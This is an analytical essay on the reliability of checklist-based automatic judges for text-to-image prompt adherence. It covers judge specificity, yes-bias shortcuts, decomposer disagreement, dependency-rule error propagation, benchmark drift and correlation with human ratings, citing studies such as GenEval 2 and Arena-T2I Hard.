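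The effect on a score is easy to work out if we ignore dependencies between questions. Let F be the share of requirements that a picture really meets, s the share of met requirements that the judge accepts, and c its specificity. On average,

score = s × F + (1 − c) × (1 − F)

The second term is the credit for failures that the judge missed. The published figures imply that s is about 0.97 and c about 0.83 for Gemini 3 Flash, and that s is about 0.99 and c about 0.49 for Qwen3-VL-32B.

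| True adherence | Score from the stronger judge | Score from the weaker judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

Judge errors shrink the measured gaps between systems. A true gap of 40 points becomes 32 with the stronger judge and 19 with the weaker one. But the order of the systems doesn't change if the judge makes errors at the same rate on every system's pictures.

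A judge might overlook more mistakes in polished pictures, as people seem to. Suppose two systems both meet 70% of requirements, but the judge catches 83% of the first system's failures and only 63% of the second's. The first would score 0.73 and the second 0.79, and six points is enough to lift a system from sixth place to third on Arena-T2I Hard. But such errors can't easily explain the biggest disagreement with voters, the 18-point gap between Recraft and Hunyuan. If both met 70% of requirements, the judge would have to catch, for example, 90% of Hunyuan's failures and only 30% of Recraft's to produce that gap.

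The judge test didn't include pictures from the eleven leading systems or the 310 hard prompts. Those systems' failures are often small, like a missing lip ring, and may be harder to spot than an older generator's. A direct check would need only about 250 labelled failures from each of two systems to detect a difference between 85% and 75% specificity.

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to such a check. People marked each requirement separately on pictures that eight generators made from prompts with three to ten requirements. The paper compares these labels with Soft-TIFA, a checklist method that averages the probabilities a judge model gives to the right answers. By the human labels, the weakest generator met 33.7% of requirements and the strongest 84.4%. Their Soft-TIFA scores were 40.8% and 82.8%, so the gap shrank from 51 points to 42, much as the formula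 above predicts. Both methods ranked the eight generators in the same order.

### Answers taken from the text

A judge model can also get answers right without using the picture. *Counterfactual VQA* (2020) describes an early set of questions about photographs. Answering yes to every question that began "Do you see a" was right nearly 90% of the time, because people tended to ask about things they could see. Checklists are similarly skewed toward yes, because they ask about things the prompt requested and a good generator draws most of them. The judge in Arena-T2I Hard also reads the original prompt alongside the picture, which makes yes even easier to guess.

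*What makes a good metric?* (Ross, Hall and colleagues, 2024) examined TIFA, DSG and a related method called VPEval, and concluded that all three probably rely on shortcuts such as a bias towards answering yes. It also reported scores for real photographs. People had written the captions to describe these photographs, so a perfect checklist should give scores near 100%. TIFA averaged 83.0% and DSG 79.2%, and one generator's pictures scored higher than the photographs on both. Faulty questions or wrong answers must account for most of the photographs' shortfall.

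Scores for these photographs also tended to fall as the captions got longer, with a Spearman correlation of −0.45 for TIFA and −0.74 for DSG. No generator was involved, so the questions or the judge must have got worse, which is a worry for prompts of 430 words. However, the correlations measure only how consistently scores fell, not how steeply, and Hu, Liu and colleagues found that TIFA's scores for photographs stayed fairly level as captions named more things.

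Ross and colleagues report that scores had almost no correlation with "visual properties", which they measured from the words of the prompts, for example by how easily a word calls up a mental image. The result is therefore weak evidence for their suggestion that the methods make too little use of the image itself.

The judge in that study, BLIP-2, is much weaker than today's judges, but *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) cites recent evidence that modern models still take answers from the text. The paper measures this by withholding the image. Anyone who publishes a checklist could run the same test, or show the judge a picture made from a different prompt.

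The specificity figure is the best reply to this objection. A judge that always answered yes would have a specificity of zero, but the two better judges reached at least 0.81, so they must be using the picture most of the time. Guesses from the text could still explain some of the failures they accept.

### Questions written by a different model

Ban and colleagues tested how much the ranking depends on which model writes the questions by replacing the decomposer with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and keeping the same judge. The two rankings of the eleven systems had a Spearman correlation of 0.982, and the only changes were that two pairs of adjacent systems swapped places. One swap was at the top, where Grok scored 0.803 and the previously first-ranked Gemini model scored 0.802.

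Every system's score fell by 0.05 to 0.09, which the researchers attribute to GPT-5.4 writing more questions. But more questions alone wouldn't lower the share a system passes, so the new ones must have been harder, perhaps because they covered finer details. Another model would split the same prompt into different questions, so a score of 0.855 doesn't mean that a system carries out 85.5% of any long prompt.

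The two decomposers agreed much less on single prompts. When the researchers compared the eleven systems' scores one prompt at a time, the average Spearman correlation between the decomposers was only 0.68. These differences largely cancel out over hundreds of prompts, so the ranking of systems is more reliable than a judgment about which system drew a particular bakery poster best. The disagreement on single prompts also matters for training, because GRPO rewards pictures by comparing them with others made from the same prompt and can't average over prompts first.

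The paper gives two different figures for the length of the original checklists. Gemini 3 Pro wrote an average of 30.8 questions per prompt according to the description of the benchmark, but about 10 according to the account of the decomposer test, compared with about 43 for GPT-5.4. The decomposer test leaves out 67 prompts that the researchers couldn't score with both sets of questions, but this can't explain the difference. Even if all 67 had the maximum of 88 questions, the other 243 would average about 15.

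Either the figure of 10 is a mistake or the test used shorter checklists than the published ranking did. A mistake seems more likely, because each system's score with the Gemini questions is within about 0.01 of its published score. If it is a mistake, GPT-5.4 wrote about 40% more questions rather than four times as many, and the test was less severe than the paper suggests.

Two decomposers can also agree because they leave out the same requirements. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, compared machine-written and human-written checklists for InFoBench's text instructions. More than half of the 274 items they examined appeared in both. The items found only in the human lists mostly checked the format of the answer, which suggests a language model can systematically overlook one kind of requirement.

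GenEval 2 generates both its prompts and its checklist questions from templates, so the questions don't leave out any part of the prompt. This works for prompts like "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo" but not for the prompts that people type into an arena.

### How one wrong answer spreads

Under the dependency rule, one mistake by the judge can fail several questions. When Gemini 3 Flash answered the questions about the eight-armed Vishnu one at a time, it accepted the peepal tree, its green leaves and the sunlight filtering through it, and rejected only the detail of the bark. When it answered all the questions at once, it marked the peepal tree as absent from the background, so all four questions failed.

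That one changed answer took three marks off the picture's score, two of them for details that the same judge had accepted. The two disputed answers about the arms on each shoulder took off three more, including one for a hand. Together, the three disputed answers lowered the score by six of the 33 marks, or 18 percentage points.

The question "Is there a peepal tree in the background?" made this worse because it checks for a tree, its species and its position at once. A judge that detected a tree but could not confirm its species would also have failed the image on the question about leaves. Asking first whether there is a tree would have reduced this problem.

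The rule also leaves some contradictions in place. When Gemini 3 Flash answered one question at a time, it marked Vishnu as having four arms on each shoulder but not eight in total.

Mistakes accumulate down a chain of dependent questions. If the judge accepts 97% of the requirements that a picture meets, and its errors are independent, a correct detail with two questions above it passes only 0.97³, or 91%, of the time. Long chains are uncommon in ordinary arena prompts, but some questions have many others directly beneath them. The most for any question in the 10,000 training prompts was 52, so a wrong "no" to that question could lower a picture's score by 53 marks.

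Supporters can answer that the questions at the top mostly ask whether an object is present, which is usually the easiest thing to judge. Large swings also seem uncommon. Across the 100 test prompts, asking the questions together and asking them separately gave the same answer 93.8% of the time on average, and the two sets of whole-picture scores had a correlation of at least 0.89 for every judge. The Vishnu picture gives more reason to distrust a single picture's score than a ranking based on 310 prompts.

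### Equal weights and vague requirements

Under the dependency rule, a missing main subject lowers the score more than a missing earring does. But the rule adds no weight to an important detail that no other questions depend on, such as the exact wording of the bakery's headline.

The decomposer is instructed to list the questions from most to least important, but their order doesn't affect the score. A weighted score could use the order, though someone would first have to check that it matches what users care about. Equal weights are easy to understand, however, and a buyer who has the individual answers can apply different weights. A bakery, for example, could reject every poster that fails the question about the headline.

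A high average can also hide how rarely a system meets every requirement in a prompt. On GenEval 2, people judged that the best generator met 85.3% of individual requirements but fully satisfied only 35.8% of prompts. Kamath and colleagues therefore offer a second version of Soft-TIFA that uses the geometric mean (the Nth root of the product of N probabilities), which falls much more than the ordinary mean when one requirement clearly fails. If the judge gives three requirements probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, the ordinary mean is 0.65 and the geometric mean is 0.44.

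Other requirements are hard to phrase as yes/no questions. The Vishnu prompt specifies a photorealistic style, and Gemini 3 Flash's answer was no when this was checked separately and yes when it was checked along with everything else. There may be no right answer, since a picture can be photorealistic in its lighting but not in its faces.

Adherence scores can also miss a lack of coherence. A bakery poster could contain every requested object in the right place and still look like a collage of unrelated photographs. Ban and colleagues treat such faults as a matter of appearance, not adherence, so the poster would still score 1.00. A voter would probably mark it down without needing to define what was wrong.

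### Judges that fall behind the generators

An automatic test can become less accurate over time even if nobody changes it. The original GenEval, introduced in 2023, checks pictures with an object detector and CLIP. At the time, it agreed with people on 83% of pictures. Kamath and colleagues later collected more than 23,000 human judgements on pictures from eight generators. The table shows seven of these generators, from the oldest family to the newest systems.

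| Generator | GenEval score | Pictures that people judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

GenEval's scores were nearly right for the two oldest generators but almost 18 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. They also placed that system third, while people ranked it first. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. GenEval's detector was trained on ordinary photographs, and newer generators make pictures that differ from the ones it handled well.

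*EPIC* (2026), a study of a method for controlling generators, gives a more recent example. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 of the method's pictures that GenEval had failed and judged 190 of them correct. The review didn't include pictures that GenEval had passed, so it can't show how many of those were wrong.

Drift also affects some of the training results. Shen and colleagues found a small loss of adherence with SRPO on GenEval, but it is well within the range of such errors. Training that changes a picture's style could change how accurately the detector scores it, even if adherence stays the same.

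Checklists with a modern judge model seem to drift more slowly. Kamath and colleagues tried three versions of the Qwen judge, released between August 2024 and September 2025, with two scoring methods, Soft-TIFA and VQAScore. VQAScore uses a single question about whether the picture shows the whole prompt, and the score is the probability of a yes. Its agreement with people kept falling on generators released after the judge, while Soft-TIFA's fell less. The researchers suggest that small questions are less sensitive to changes in how pictures look, but warn that Soft-TIFA could still drift over a longer period. Two of them, Yushi Hu and Ranjay Krishna, also helped to develop TIFA.

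The 93.0% for Gemini 3 Flash looks somewhat optimistic because the pictures in that test came from a generator older than the judge. VQAScore also agreed best with people when it scored pictures from generators older than itself. The figure would need rechecking for each new generation of image systems.

### Agreement with people's ratings

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve automatic measures with human scores for 2,400 pictures. The human scores came from T2I-CompBench++, a test of how well pictures match the objects, attributes and relations in short prompts. The table gives the Spearman correlations for seven of the measures in four of the eight categories.

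| Measure | Type | Colour | Position in two dimensions | Counting | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | one question | 0.678 | 0.533 | 0.473 | 0.638 |
| TIFA | checklist | 0.684 | 0.311 | 0.526 | 0.519 |
| DSG | checklist with dependencies | 0.599 | 0.328 | 0.469 | 0.411 |
| ImageReward | reward model | 0.580 | 0.394 | 0.484 | 0.424 |
| HPS | reward model | 0.219 | 0.410 | 0.471 | 0.270 |
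| PickScore | reward model | 0.263 | 0.299 | 0.337 | 0.167 |
| Aesthetic Score | looks only | 0.056 | 0.136 | 0.036 | 0.051 |

No measure was best in every category. On complex prompts, scores from both checklists matched human judgments far better than PickScore did, which supports using checklists to measure adherence. But DSG matched those judgments no better than ImageReward, a reward model, and a single question about the whole prompt did better than either checklist.

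VQAScore may lead partly because it gives graded scores. Kasaei and colleagues found that the question-based measures, including VQAScore, often gave scores near the maximum, but a checklist of only a few yes/no questions also produces many exact ties. The results on GenEval 2 fit this explanation. Kamath and colleagues measured how often each method scores a correct picture above an incorrect one, where guessing would get 50%. TIFA scored 91.6%, VQAScore 92.4%, and Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean 94.5%. Splitting the prompt into several questions therefore beat asking a single question only when the answers were also graded. Arena-T2I Hard uses yes/no answers, but its 30 questions per prompt make ties less likely.

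Both studies used prompts much shorter than those in Arena-T2I Hard. Kasaei and colleagues also used pictures from old generators, mostly early versions of Stable Diffusion and methods built on them.

For text, the benefit of checklists depends on the task. Furuhashi and colleagues had eight language models judge answers with and without six kinds of checklist. The models worked through the checklist and then gave their own overall verdict, so the study did not test scores calculated from checklist answers. When the models chose between two answers, using a checklist only where a model's repeated verdicts disagreed made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of model and checklist. When they marked single answers from 1 to 5, the same approach made no significant difference in any combination.

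The human marks may be part of the reason. The experts who marked those single answers agreed only moderately with one another, with correlations of 0.353 on the easier instructions and 0.519 on the harder ones, so the judges were measured against inconsistent marks.

Furuhashi and colleagues also removed checklist items one at a time to find those that made the judge's marks agree less with people's. They read a sample of these items and found more than 85% of them reasonable. Of the reasonable ones, 77% matched criteria in the human-written checklists. So an item can check a genuine requirement and still lower agreement with overall marks, perhaps because the people giving those marks paid little attention to that requirement. Labels for individual requirements, like those that Ban and colleagues and Kamath and colleagues collected, are therefore a better test of a checklist than overall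 ratings.
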